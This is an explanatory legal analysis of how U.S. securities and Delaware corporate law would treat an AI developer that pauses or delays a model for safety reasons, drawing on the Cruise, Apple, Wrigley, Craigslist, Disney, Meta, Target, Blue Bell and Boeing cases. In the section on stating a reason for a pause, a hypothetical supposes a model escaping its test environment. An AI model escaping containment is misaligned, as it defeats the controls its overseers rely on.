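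Apple partly lost a similar argument in an earlier investor lawsuit. In November 2018 its chief executive, Tim Cook, told analysts that he would not put China among the emerging markets where Apple was under pressure. Two months later Apple cut its revenue forecast and blamed China. In November 2020 the judge dismissed some of the investors' claims and let others continue, according to Shearman's *Northern District Of California Pares Claims In Putative Class Action*. Claims based on the China remark were among those that survived, and Apple later settled for $490 million.

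An announced launch date creates little legal risk for a developer considering a safety pause. The developer can say that it expects to release a model in the spring, that it has not finished its safety tests, and that a bad result could delay or stop the release. If the tests then go badly and the developer says so, a shareholder would have very little basis to sue. The risk arises when executives repeat the date after they know it is wrong.

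### When optimism is too vague to sue over

Judges would probably consider it puffery for Apple to call its new technology a "breakthrough", since no particular result would prove the claim wrong. The same goes for an AI company's statements to investors that it is excited about its next model or takes safety seriously. Unlike the protection for forecasts, the rule on puffery also covers statements about the present.

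Context can make a vague assurance specific enough to support a fraud claim. In *Warshaw v. Xoma* (1996), a drug company had assured investors that everything was fine with its application for approval of a new drug. The Ninth Circuit allowed a fraud claim because the investors alleged that the company already knew the drug would not be approved. "Everything is fine" had a definite meaning to people waiting for that one decision, and "testing is going well" could have just as definite a meaning to investors waiting for a developer's flagship model.

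A suit against The Trade Desk, which sells software for buying online advertising, also concerns what the company said about its progress. In February 2025 the company missed its own revenue forecast and attributed this partly to the slow rollout of Kokai, its AI-based platform. The delay, like Siri's, had nothing to do with safety. The company's shares fell by about a third in a day, and investors sued, alleging that executives had praised the rollout while knowing it was in trouble.

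### How Cruise described the crash

Investors valued Cruise, GM's robotaxi business, at about $30 billion in February 2021, and GM later said Cruise could bring in $50 billion a year by the end of the decade. Judge Shalina Kumar, who is hearing the investors' case in Michigan, described what happened to Cruise in a ruling of March 28, 2025 (*In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation*, available on FindLaw). At that stage, she had to accept the investors' factual allegations as true.

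On the evening of October 2, 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then started to pull over with her still underneath, dragging her about 20 feet and seriously injuring her.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and other executives knew about the dragging within hours. Early the next morning Vogt said he wanted to approve any video or statement before it went to the media, according to a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel that Cruise later released. That day Cruise gave journalists a video that ended before the dragging, and talking points saying the car had come to a complete stop immediately after the impact. It told some regulators the truth but withheld the full video from others. Cruise later admitted that it had also sent federal investigators a false report and agreed to pay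 a $500,000 criminal fine.

On October 6, *Forbes* reported a local politician's allegation that the car had dragged the woman. Cruise replied that it had shared all relevant information with regulators and had nothing to add.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. It said the cars were an unreasonable risk to the public and that Cruise had "misrepresented information related to the safety" of its technology, according to The D&O Diary's *Vehicle Safety Issues Trigger Securities Suit Against GM* (2023). Cruise publicly acknowledged the dragging the same day. It stopped driverless operations nationwide on October 26 and recalled its whole fleet on November 8, which Labaton Keller Sucharow's *In re General Motors Company Securities Litigation* puts at 950 cars. GM's shares fell about 2.3% on the October 24 news, 4.8% on the October 26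 news and 3% on the November 8 news. Vogt resigned on November 19, and GM stopped funding the robotaxi business a year later.

A shareholder sued on December 8, 2023, at first over both GM's airbags and Cruise. The current complaint focuses on Cruise and covers statements going back to February 2021.

### Which statements survived in March 2025

| Statement | Could investors continue? | Judge Kumar's reason |
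|---|---|---|
| Cruise could already run a revenue-generating service without further research | Yes, against all defendants | The defendants raised their objections too late |
| The cars are "fully driverless" | No | In context, this meant only that nobody sat behind the wheel |
| The cars run with "the human out of the loop" | No | Plausibly false, but nothing showed that the speaker knew it |
| The cars have "Level 4" autonomy | Yes, against Cruise, Vogt and the operating chief, Wayne West | The cars plausibly failed a published technical definition that the two men knew they did not meet, or recklessly ignored |
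| The cars are safer than a human driver | No | The investors offered no comparison with human drivers |
| The car stopped after hitting the pedestrian | Yes, against Cruise and Vogt | Vogt knew about the dragging |

Dan Ammann, Vogt's predecessor, told investors in October 2021 that Cruise had a system that could operate "without a human in the loop now". But remote staff were helping the cars. GM argued that this and similar phrases meant only that the cars had no safety driver inside. Kumar accepted this for "fully driverless", because GM had explained the term that way and Cruise had disclosed its remote operators. But she thought an investor could take Ammann's phrase to mean that no human was involved at all.

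Alston & Bird (2025) present that finding as a win for the investors, but Kumar dismissed their claim later in the same opinion because they had no facts showing that Ammann had seen the data on how often remote staff intervened.

"Level 4" was a greater legal risk for Cruise because it has an exact meaning. Under the Society of Automotive Engineers' standard, a Level 4 system does all the driving within the conditions it is designed for and brings itself to a safe stop when something goes wrong. The investors alleged that Cruise's cars often got stranded in traffic lanes, where employees had to collect them, and that remote operators assisted them 2% to 4% of the time. If so, the cars did not meet the definition. Law360's *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (2026) cites the ruling as an example of how technical jargon can hurt a company in court.

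AI developers use terms like this too. If a company publishes a scale of dangerous capabilities and tells investors that its new model falls below the "high" level, a judge could compare the test results with the company's own definition. "Our safest model yet" would be harder to challenge, because investors would need comparable results for the older models. The investors in the Cruise case had a similar problem. They described a lot of erratic driving, including trouble recognizing children, but could not show that people drive any better.

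### Who knew what

GM's executives had also called the technology Level 4, but Kumar dismissed the claims over those statements because the investors could not show that the executives knew the description was wrong. Mary Barra, GM's chief executive, chaired Cruise's board, received quarterly reports about the technology and spoke with Ammann every week. The judge did not find this enough, because nothing in the complaint suggested that Barra had seen the figures on remote assistance or on cars that failed to stop safely.

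Vogt and West received monthly reports on how often remote operators stepped in, and Cruise staff briefed them on every high or extreme safety risk. Vogt also got a phone call almost every night about cars that employees had gone out to retrieve. Kumar wrote that it would be "naïve" to attribute Vogt's statements to mere optimism. She contrasted this with a 2024 ruling for Tesla, in which investors had not identified any documents that would have shown Elon Musk that the company's software could not drive unaided.

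This creates a bad incentive, because an executive who reads the safety reports is easier to sue for fraud than one who does not. An AI company could respond by keeping alarming test results from the people who speak to investors, which would make a timely pause less likely. But recklessness also counts as scienter, so ignoring obvious warnings does not protect an executive, and directors who avoid learning about a central danger risk an oversight claim.

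### Present state of the Cruise suit

GM and its officers are now out of the case. The investors' claims over statements that Cruise was ready to earn money had survived only because the defendants objected too late, and GM asked Kumar to reconsider. On February 11, 2026, she agreed that she had made a mistake, because GM's executives had not made those statements and the investors had conceded that each defendant was responsible only for its own. *GM Wins Motion for Reconsideration, Securing Full Dismissal of Securities Class Action* (2026), by GM's lawyers at Paul, Weiss, describes the decision. Both rulings on these claims depended on what the lawyers had failed to argue or had conceded, so they offer little guidance on how a court would treat a premature statement that a product is ready for sale.

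The case against Cruise and its former executives continues. At the end of May 2026, the investors asked Kumar to certify a class, according to Law360's *Shamoon,et al v. General Motors Company et al* (2023). Because GM owns Cruise, GM's current shareholders would probably still bear much of the cost of a settlement.

The investors may have trouble proving their losses. To link the share-price fall to the claims about Level 4, they rely heavily on the November recall, when Cruise said that its software fault could cause a similar collision once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The investors converted this into 82 to 820 collisions a day, which Kumar treated as a sign that the cars failed often. But that many collisions would require about 8 billion miles of driving a day, roughly the total for all American drivers, and Cruise had 950 cars. The argument survived a motion to dismiss,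 but the defendants' experts will surely attack it.

The defendants will also argue that GM's shares fell because Cruise had lost its permits and its business, not because anyone had exposed a lie.

### An incomplete reason for stopping

Cruise's statements about the crash matter most for a developer that has to explain a pause. Cruise argued that it had been talking to journalists about a traffic accident, not to investors about GM shares. Judge Kumar rejected this argument because widely read news outlets had carried the statements and analysts would have used them to value GM. By that reasoning, a blog post about an AI safety incident can support a securities claim even if it never mentions the company's finances.

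She also rejected the argument that *Forbes* had already revealed the truth on October 6. *Forbes* had reported a politician's allegation, which Cruise had not confirmed, so investors could still argue that the share price reflected Cruise's version of events until October 24.

A precautionary pause would differ from both cases, mostly in ways that help the company. Apple's investors say that the product hardly existed, whereas a developer that holds back a finished model can show that it had a product to sell. And if nobody has been hurt, there may be no regulator demanding video of an accident, as there was in GM's case. But outsiders would then have fewer ways to learn the real reason for the pause, and the company might be tempted to give a more comfortable one.

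Suppose a developer postpones a model and blames a chip shortage, although its executives know the real reason is that the model escaped from its test environment. The shares fall from $100 to $95. Three weeks later a newspaper reports the escape, and the shares fall to $80. Investors who bought at $95 during those three weeks have a plausible claim for as much as $15 a share. If the company had given the real reason on the first day, those investors would have paid about $80 and would have no claim.

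The developer could also announce the delay without giving a reason. That would be safer than blaming the chips, because pure silence is not fraud under Rule 10b-5. But silence would be hard to maintain, because analysts would ask about the delay on the next earnings call, and any answer that gave only part of the reason would again expose the developer to a fraud claim.

Sometimes a company has good reason to keep the details private, for example if they would help someone make a weapon. It can still say that its safety tests found a serious problem and that it does not know how long the repair will take. Cruise could have said on October 3 that its car had dragged the woman and that it did not yet know why.

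## When directors give up profit: Wrigley, Craigslist, Disney, Meta and Target

Investors sued Merck, Biogen, Apple and GM over what those companies had told them. A shareholder who thinks a pause was a bad decision has to challenge the directors' judgment under state corporate law, and such challenges rarely succeed. Courts have let directors of ordinary companies quarrel with a state governor and refuse to hold night baseball games, regardless of the cost to the company. Craigslist's directors lost after admitting that they were not trying to maximize shareholders' returns, but they had also used their powers against a minority shareholder.

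Suppose the board of an AI developer, an ordinary Delaware corporation, holds back a finished model that managers expected to earn $4 billion in its first year. A rival releases a similar model a month later and nothing goes wrong. A shareholder then sues the directors for the lost $4 billion.

### What the shareholder has to overcome

Under the business judgment rule, the judge would start by presuming that the directors had made a valid decision. While that presumption stands, a Delaware court upholds any decision that has a "rational business purpose", as Chancellor Chandler (2010) explained in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*. The judge does not ask whether the decision was wise or how it turned out, so the rival's trouble-free launch would hardly matter.

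To rebut the presumption, the shareholder would normally have to show one of the following about a majority of the directors who approved the pause:

- A conflict of interest. The directors stood to gain personally, for example because they owned shares in the rival.
- Gross negligence. The directors did not inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against directors who had approved the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, after a 20-minute talk and without reading the agreement. A board that shelved its main product without asking what the safety tests had measured could face the same criticism, although an emergency would probably justify a quick temporary halt.
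- Bad faith. The directors knowingly ignored their duties, or deliberately acted for some purpose other than the company's interests.

If the shareholder rebuts the presumption, the directors have to prove that their decision was entirely fair, which is a much stricter test.

A shareholder can also allege waste, meaning that the company gave something away for so little that no person of sound business judgment could think the exchange fair. Such claims almost never succeed. In 2006 the Delaware Supreme Court rejected a waste claim over roughly $130 million in severance that Disney had paid a president who served for 14 months. A pause is even harder to call waste, because the company still owns the model and can release it later. Permanently deleting a valuable model for no reason would come closer to waste.

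### Why careless directors seldom pay

Delaware's legislature responded to *Van Gorkom* in 1986 by allowing companies to adopt exculpation clauses. If the AI developer has one, its directors owe no damages even for a grossly careless pause. The clause does not prevent a judge from issuing an order, but a judge would be very reluctant to make a company sell something its board considers dangerous.

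The exculpation clause also helps directors end a case before a judge reviews the pause, because the shareholder must first show that asking the board to sue would be futile. Since *United Food v. Zuckerberg* (2021), Delaware judges have examined the directors one at a time. A director cannot fairly consider the request if they gained a material personal benefit from the decision, face a substantial likelihood of liability for it, or lack independence from someone in either position. Asking is futile only if at least half the board is disqualified on these grounds.

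Suppose the developer has nine directors. One owns a large stake in the rival, and two others work for her. That disqualifies three directors, but the shareholder needs five. The exculpation clause makes the other six unlikely to owe damages for acting hastily, so accusing them of haste would not help, and the judge would dismiss the case.

The shareholder could ask the board to sue instead. But by asking, the shareholder concedes that the directors can consider the request, and if they refuse, the business judgment rule generally protects the refusal too.

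### Night baseball at Wrigley Field

In 1966 William Shlensky, a 27-year-old Chicago lawyer who owned two shares in the Chicago Cubs, sued to make the baseball team install lights at its stadium, according to Illinois Courts. The other 19 major league teams played night games, which made up 932 of the 1,620 games scheduled that year. The Cubs played home games only during the day and had lost money on baseball from 1961 to 1965, which Shlensky blamed on poor attendance.

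Shlensky also blamed Philip Wrigley, the team's president, who owned about 80% of the shares. He alleged that Wrigley thought baseball was a "daytime sport" and that night games would harm the neighborhood. He further alleged that Wrigley had admitted he did not care whether lights would make the Cubs more money, and that the other directors went along with him.

In *Shlensky v. Wrigley* (1968), an Illinois appeals court assumed these allegations were true and still upheld the dismissal of the case. It found no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest. It also suggested business reasons that Wrigley had not given: fans might stay away from a stadium in a poor neighborhood, and the team had a long-term interest in its property's value. The judges said they were not deciding whether Wrigley was right.

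Other parts of the ruling would help the AI developer's directors more directly. The court held that directors are not negligent merely because they decide differently from other companies' directors, so a rival's release of a similar model would be weak evidence of negligence. Shlensky had also failed to show that night games would increase the Cubs' profits. He had counted the extra ticket sales and the price of the lights, but not the cost of running the lights or the other costs of night games. A shareholder who claims $4 billion in lost sales would also have to subtract the costs of selling the model, including those from the accidents and lawsuits that the board was worried about.

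The decision is not binding in Delaware, although the Cubs were a Delaware corporation and the Illinois judges relied partly on Delaware standards. The judges also distinguished *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co.* (1919), the best-known American case against directors who put other interests first. In that case, the Michigan Supreme Court made Ford pay a larger dividend after Henry Ford said he wanted to spread the benefits of the business more widely. But it refused to stop him from expanding his factories, because judges "are not business experts".

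### How Craigslist's directors lost

Craigslist, the classified advertising website, charged only for job ads in some cities and for apartment listings in New York. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, James Buckmaster, owned most of the company and regarded it as a community service. A third shareholder, who wanted to charge for more of the site, sold his 28.4% stake to eBay in 2004 in a deal worth $32 million, half of which went to Newmark and Buckmaster.

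In 2007 eBay launched a competing site in the United States, as its contract allowed. Newmark and Buckmaster responded on January 1, 2008 with measures against eBay:

| Measure | Effect on eBay | Test the judge applied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A "poison pill", which threatens to dilute anyone who acquires too many shares | It could not buy more shares or sell its stake as a single block | Directors must prove a real threat and a reasonable response | Struck down |
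| A staggered board, with only one seat up for election each year | It lost the power to elect a director by itself | Business judgment rule | Upheld |
| New shares for owners who gave Craigslist the first chance to buy their stock | eBay refused, and its stake fell to 24.9% | Entire fairness | Struck down |

The two men defended the poison pill as a way to protect Craigslist's public-service culture after their deaths. Chandler found that they had instead wanted to punish eBay, and that they had not shown that the supposed culture made the company more valuable. He admired their wish to serve the public, but held that directors of a for-profit company with other investors must try to increase its value for shareholders.

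Chandler did not order Craigslist to charge for more advertisements, and eBay was not challenging its prices, although people often cite that sentence as proof that directors must maximize profit. He also wrote that under the business judgment rule, courts do not question rational judgments about how treating workers well or giving to charity will eventually benefit shareholders. The directors lost on the poison pill because courts review takeover defenses more strictly and make directors prove that they had a proper reason.

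An AI developer's board would be in a similar position if it adopted a poison pill to keep out an investor who wanted to release the company's models faster. The board would need evidence that the investor threatened the company's value, and a general commitment to safety might not be enough. Holding back a model, however, is an ordinary operating decision, much closer to Craigslist's decision not to charge for most advertisements.

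### Disney's quarrel with Florida

In early 2022 Florida's legislature passed a bill restricting classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Disney, which employs many people in the state, took no public position at first, and its staff protested. The board held a special meeting on March 8. The next day the chief executive, Robert Chapek, told shareholders that Disney opposed the bill.

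Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, retaliated. In April 2022 the state passed a law to dissolve the special district that let Disney run the land around Walt Disney World much like a county government. In February 2023 the state took control of the district instead. Disney's shares fell from $145.70 on March 1, 2022 to $91.84 on July 14, but it is not clear how much of the fall the dispute caused.

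Kenneth Simeone, a shareholder since 1973, demanded Disney's internal records to investigate whether the directors had put their politics ahead of the company. To get them, he needed only a "credible basis" to suspect wrongdoing, the lowest standard of proof in Delaware law. In *Simeone v. Walt Disney Company* (2023), Vice Chancellor Will ruled that he did not have one.

Will described speaking out as an ordinary business decision. Silence might have avoided the governor's anger, but it could have damaged morale among the employees and creative staff on whom Disney depends. The directors had met and discussed the problem before deciding. She found no evidence that anyone had warned Disney of financial retaliation before Chapek spoke.

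An AI developer's board could give much the same reasons for a pause. If the researchers who build its models would leave after a reckless release, keeping them is a business reason to wait. Simeone also argued that some directors were biased because they were involved with groups that opposed the bill. Will held that involvement with a nonprofit is not in itself a conflict of interest, so a director's ties to an AI safety charity alone should not remove the rule's protection from a pause.

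She rejected the demand for other reasons as well. A lawyer had approached Simeone, a conservative legal group was advancing the costs, and Simeone testified that his only aim was to learn who had made the decision. Disney had already given him the relevant board minutes. *Section 220 Demands*, a guide for investors, calls the ruling a notable exception to a trend of courts finding that shareholders have a proper purpose. Another judge might let a shareholder with a more convincing motive see some documents about a pause.

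### Delaware's 2025 limits on records demands

Delaware has since made records demands harder. Senate Bill 21, which became law in March 2025, limits most shareholders to a list of formal documents, including board minutes, materials the board received in connection with its decisions, and questionnaires about directors' independence. Shareholders must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and the records must relate specifically to that purpose.

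Simeone wanted three years of emails among the directors and Chapek. Even under the old law, judges generally refused emails if the formal records were good enough. A shareholder who wants emails now must show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those particular records are essential. But the new list includes the independence questionnaires, which Disney had refused to give Simeone.

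If a company has no minutes, however, a judge can order it to produce their functional equivalent, which might include emails. An AI developer's board therefore has another reason to keep minutes that record a decision to pause.

Overall, Senate Bill 21 protects directors more than it protects safety, because its new limits make it harder to investigate a failure to pause as well as a pause. If engineers warned executives by email that a model was dangerous and the warning never reached the board, it may not appear in any document on the list. Shareholders would then have less evidence for an oversight claim.

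The law also makes it easier to defend deals in which directors or a controlling shareholder have a personal interest. Directors, officers and controllers can avoid both damages and court orders if they follow the law's approval procedures, according to Skadden's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions* (2026). For most such deals, that means approval by an informed committee of disinterested directors or by the disinterested shareholders.

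A pause could lead to a deal with an insider, though it is not normally one itself. If a developer stopped training a model and rented the idle computers to another company its controlling shareholder owned, other shareholders might suspect that the pause was a pretext for the rental. An independent committee's approval could protect the rental agreement, but it would not prove that the pause was justified.

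Thomas Drew Rutledge, a shareholder in Clearway Energy, challenged the new rules in a suit over the company's $117 million purchase of assets from its controlling shareholder, according to Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives*. On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against him, holding that the law does not unconstitutionally strip the Court of Chancery of its powers or unconstitutionally cancel claims that shareholders already had, according to Reed Smith's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21*. The law therefore applies even to earlier deals, unless a suit was already pending or complete by February 17, 2025.

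The ruling upheld sections 1 and 3 of the act, according to Debevoise's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Statutory Safe Harbor* (2026). The court did not rule on section 2, which limits records demands and remains in force.

### Meta and shareholders' other investments

Most large shareholders own stakes in hundreds of companies. If an AI model caused a financial crisis or a pandemic, they could lose far more on their other investments than they gained from the developer. One could argue that directors who serve their shareholders must therefore consider the damage to the whole economy.

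James McRitchie made this argument against the directors of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. He alleged that they had pursued the company's profits in ways that harmed society and therefore Meta's diversified shareholders. Meta had found that Instagram made body image problems worse for one in three teenage girls, but allegedly did nothing because it needed young users. The board had cited $5 billion of safety spending, while Meta spent more than $44 billion buying back its own shares in 2021.

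Vice Chancellor Laster dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* in 2024. He held that directors owe duties to shareholders as investors in that company and should aim to increase its long-term value. Even if Meta's business harmed other companies, its directors did not breach their duties merely by letting the harm continue. He noted that a company could choose a different rule in its charter.

For example, suppose the AI developer is worth $60 billion, and its model will either earn $4 billion or cause a disaster that does $100 billion of damage. The directors put the chance of disaster at 5%.

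- Counting everyone's losses, the expected gain from a release is 95% × $4 billion, or $3.8 billion, and the expected loss is 5% × $100 billion, or $5 billion. Holding the model back is better by $1.2 billion.
- Counting only the developer's shareholders, the expected loss is 5% × $60 billion, or $3 billion, because they cannot lose more than the company is worth. Releasing the model is better by $0.8 billion.

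A pause makes financial sense for the developer's shareholders only if the chance of disaster is above 6.25%, but for everyone together the threshold is about 3.8%. If the chance is between those figures, the shareholders profit from a risk that mostly falls on others, and under *McRitchie* the directors have no duty to prevent this.

But the directors may still pause. Nobody can measure the chance of such a disaster precisely, and a judge would not overrule a board for estimating it at 7% instead of 5%. Some commentators worry that Laster's broad language could obscure this freedom. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) argues that directors can reduce harm to outsiders even though they do not have to.

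### Which reasons for a pause are safest

The cases suggest roughly how a Delaware judge would treat the reasons that an ordinary company's board might record for a pause.

| Reason in the minutes | Legal strength |
|---|---|
| An accident could bring lawsuits, a government ban or the loss of major customers | Very strong |
| Our best researchers would leave if we released this model | Very strong, and close to Disney's reason |
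| A disaster would hurt our shareholders' other investments | Weaker alone, because directors serve shareholders as investors in this company |
| It would be wrong to release this, even if waiting ruins the company | Weakest, because it puts something else ahead of the company's value |

A board that gave the last reason would not necessarily lose. A judge might think of a business reason for the board, as the Illinois court did for Wrigley. But a statement like this could be evidence of bad faith, which an exculpation clause does not cover. If at least half the directors had endorsed the statement, it could also help a shareholder show that asking the board to sue would be futile.

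Releasing a dangerous product usually endangers the business too, so a board can give both ethical and financial reasons for holding it back, as long as the directors believe both. The hardest case to defend would be a permanent halt to a company's only valuable product, since the directors would struggle to explain how that increases the company's long-term value. Directors of a public benefit corporation have more freedom to make that decision because they must also weigh interests other than the shareholders'.

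None of the state-law cases in this section ended with directors paying damages for a cautious operating decision. Even the Craigslist directors only had to undo two of their measures.

### How Target's investors avoided the business judgment rule

Investors can sometimes avoid all these obstacles by suing over what the company said about the decision. In May 2023 the retailer Target sold Pride Month merchandise, and some customers boycotted the company in response. America First Legal, a conservative advocacy group, sued Target that August on behalf of a shareholder, Brian Craig.

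Craig would have had little chance of proving that the directors breached their duties by selling the merchandise. Instead, he claimed under federal securities law that Target had misled investors by failing to warn properly of a boycott in its proxy statements, the documents sent to shareholders before a vote, and Target then lost $10 billion in market value, according to Hogan Lovells' *Federal District Court Denies Target's Motion to Dismiss Securities Claims*. He also alleged that the board had watched for criticism from activists who wanted more diversity measures but overlooked a possible backlash from people who opposed them.

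Target answered that it had disclosed the risks and that Craig was really attacking a business judgment. It argued that securities law does not protect investors from the results of risks they knew about, according to Mintz's *Target Strikes Back at Shareholder's Reverse Social Justice Suit*. That is correct if the disclosure was adequate, but Judge John Badalamenti would not assume it was. On December 4, 2024, he let Craig pursue claims that Target had misled investors about its efforts to guard against social and political risks, according to Insurance Journal's *Target Must Face Shareholder Lawsuit Over Pride Backlash, Judge Rules* (2024).

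The ruling encouraged others to sue. A class complaint published by the Florida Attorney General (2025) repeats the substance of Craig's allegations and adds claims for a wider group of investors. It sues Target's directors under a federal provision that makes people liable if they control a company that breaks securities law. A Delaware-style exculpation clause would not protect them from this claim, because it covers only breaches of directors' duties under state law.

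ESG Dive reported that Badalamenti had refused to move Craig's case to Minnesota, where Target has its headquarters. But the consolidated class actions moved there in November 2025, according to Law360's *Craig v. Target Corporation et al*. By June 2026 the court had chosen two law firms to lead the case for the investors, who now say the merchandise was "exceptionally offensive" (Price (2026), *2 Firms To Lead Target Investor Suit Over Pride Month Merch*). The investors filed an amended complaint on August 6, and Kessler Topaz's *Target Corporation* lists the case as ongoing before Judge Nancy Brasel.

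The investors have not proved anything yet, and Brasel may view the new complaint differently. They will also have to show that Target's shares fell because the truth about its risk monitoring came out. If the shares fell only because customers were angry, the investors should lose.

An AI developer could face a similar suit after a pause. Suppose it states in its proxy statement that the board monitors both the dangers of releasing models and the commercial cost of delaying them, but the directors have received reports only on the dangers. If the company then holds back its main model and the shares fall, investors could claim that the statement was false. Even if the pause was an excellent decision, the business judgment rule would not protect the statement. The company would be much safer if it had described the board's work accurately.

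## When directors fail to stop: Blue Bell and Boeing

Shareholders can also sue directors for failing to stop a dangerous product. Blue Bell Creameries sold ice cream contaminated with listeria, a bacterium that killed three of its customers. Boeing's 737 MAX stayed in service after a first crash, and a second one killed another 157 people. In both cases, shareholders accused the directors of neglecting safety, and Delaware judges let them pursue the claim, whereas a court dismissed William Shlensky's suit against the Chicago Cubs' directors.

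### What an oversight claim requires

Oversight claims date from *Caremark*, a 1996 Delaware case. Shareholders allege either that the directors made no real attempt to set up a system for reporting the company's central risks to the board, or that they had such a system but consciously ignored its warnings.

Both forms require bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. A director who knows that nobody reports to the board on safety, and leaves it that way, may have acted in bad faith, while one who reads the safety reports and misjudges them has been careless at worst. Delaware treats bad faith as a breach of the duty of loyalty, so an exculpation clause does not cover it.

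The business judgment rule protects only actions, as Open Casebook's *Marchand v. Barnhill (Del. 2019)* points out, so it does not protect a board that never considers a danger. But inactive directors still have strong protection, because a plaintiff must prove bad faith. The judge in *Caremark* called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

### Listeria at Blue Bell

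Blue Bell made almost nothing but ice cream. From 2009 on, inspectors repeatedly found problems at its plants, such as condensation dripping into cartons. Tests for listeria came back positive five times in 2013 and ten times in 2014. Executives knew this but, according to the shareholder's complaint, never told the board.

Blue Bell's board met in February 2015, six days after Texas officials told the company that they too had found listeria, but the directors did not discuss the finding. They first heard about the problem the following week, after a limited recall, and left the response to management. In April Blue Bell recalled all its products. It closed its plants and laid off more than a third of its staff, and the resulting cash crisis forced it to accept an investment that diluted its shareholders.

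The trial judge dismissed the suit. Blue Bell had sanitation manuals, outside auditors and regular government inspections, and its executives briefed the board on operations. He thought the shareholder was really complaining that the monitoring had worked badly, which is not enough for an oversight claim.

The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the decision. Chief Justice Strine (2019) explained in *Marchand v. Barnhill* that the manuals and inspections showed what management was doing, but the board itself had no system for monitoring food safety. It had no committee for the subject, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring executives to report on it. The minutes, which the shareholder had obtained through a books-and-records demand, did not mention listeria, and that omission became evidence against the directors.

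The standard is still easy to meet. Strine noted that directors usually win if the board had a relevant committee, regular reports or outside monitors. In 2015 a Delaware judge dismissed an oversight suit against GM's directors even though defective cars had killed customers, because GM had a system for reporting risks to the board and the shareholders argued only that it should have been better. An AI developer's board could protect itself similarly, with a safety committee that meets regularly and reads the test results.

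### What Boeing's board did between the crashes

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which tended to tip its nose up. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down, but let it rely on a single sensor that often failed. Boeing also did not properly explain the software to pilots. In both crashes, MCAS forced the plane down.

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) describes what the board did next. Vice Chancellor Zurn took the facts from the shareholders' complaint and Boeing's internal documents, and they have not been tested at trial.

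| Date | Event | The board's response |
|---|---|---|
| October 29, 2018 | A Lion Air 737 MAX crashes, killing 189 people | None for a week |
| November 5 | The chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, emails the directors that the fleet is safe | Accepts this |
| November 12–13 | The *Wall Street Journal* reports that Boeing withheld information about MCAS; Muilenburg calls this "categorically false" | Does not challenge him |
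| November 23 | Muilenburg holds a conference call about the crash | Attendance is optional, and nobody keeps minutes |
| December 16–17 | Regular board meeting | Spends five minutes on a legal memo that includes the crash, and concentrates on production problems |
| February 24–25, 2019 | Regular board meeting | Delays any internal investigation until regulators finish theirs or the board decides that one is appropriate |
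| March 10 | An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashes, killing 157 people | |

Some information did reach the directors. Muilenburg's notes for the November call explained MCAS and mentioned a planned software update. Soon after the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had estimated that without a fix the existing fleet would have a fatal MCAS crash every two to three years on average. Boeing's own analysis also found the risk unacceptable, but management did not tell the board.

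No agenda or minutes from November 2018 to March 2019 mention grounding the plane. After the second crash, Muilenburg told the directors that foreign regulators were grounding it because of "public/political pressure", and he lobbied President Trump to keep it flying. The board did not discuss whether Boeing should ground the fleet until March 13, after the FAA had done so. Muilenburg later acknowledged that better information would have supported grounding the plane shortly after the first crash.

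Zurn faulted the directors for failing to look into the 737 MAX's safety. She did not rule that they should have grounded the plane in November. If they had studied the software, questioned the engineers and rationally decided to keep the plane in service, the shareholders would have had a much harder case to make, although directors who had read the FAA's estimate might have struggled to justify that decision.

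### Why the claim survived

The shareholders relied on both forms of the claim. On the first, Zurn found the same gaps at Boeing as at Blue Bell. No committee was responsible for airplane safety, the board did not discuss it regularly, and employees had no way to bring safety complaints to the directors.

Boeing replied that the board had an audit committee and had followed the FAA's certification of the plane. Zurn answered that the committee dealt mainly with financial risks and that the directors had followed certification to plan production and sales. By that reasoning, an AI developer's board is not overseeing safety if it follows a model's safety tests only to schedule the launch.

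Zurn also found unusually direct evidence of bad faith. Five days after the second crash, director Arthur Collins proposed devoting a whole board meeting to quality. He recalled that every board meeting at another company had begun with product safety. Boeing's lead director, David Calhoun, had served on that board with him. Calhoun later told newspapers that Boeing's board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the plane. According to the complaint, neither claim was true. She inferred that at least Calhoun knew what the board should have been doing.

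For the second form, Zurn treated the Lion Air crash as a warning that the board ignored. The directors did not need an internal reporting system to learn about the crash, because it was in the news. An AI developer's directors would also find it hard to claim they didn't know about a widely reported incident involving their own model.

She dismissed the shareholders' other claims. They could not sue over the board's decision to let Muilenburg leave with about $38.6 million in stock awards, because the directors could rationally have wanted to avoid a damaging public fight. The claims against the executives failed because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unable to decide for itself whether to sue them.

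Before suing, the shareholders obtained more than 44,000 documents from Boeing. Delaware limited records demands in 2025, so an email like Collins's would now be harder to get. But shareholders can still request the board's formal records, and most of the case rested on what was missing from them.

### Who paid the $237.5 million

Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million two months after Zurn's ruling. The directors' and executives' insurers paid the money to Boeing, not to the investors who sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *Boeing Directors Agree to $237.5 Million 737 Max Settlement* (2021). Boeing received that sum minus fees and expenses, and neither the company nor the directors admitted wrongdoing, as OPB reported in *Boeing settles with funds that sued after 737 Max crashes* (2021).

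Zurn later approved the deal. Lieff Cabraser, one of the shareholders' law firms, calls it the largest cash settlement of an oversight claim in a Delaware court. The crashes had cost Boeing more than $20 billion, so the settlement recovered little more than 1% of the loss.

### Breaking the law or taking a business risk

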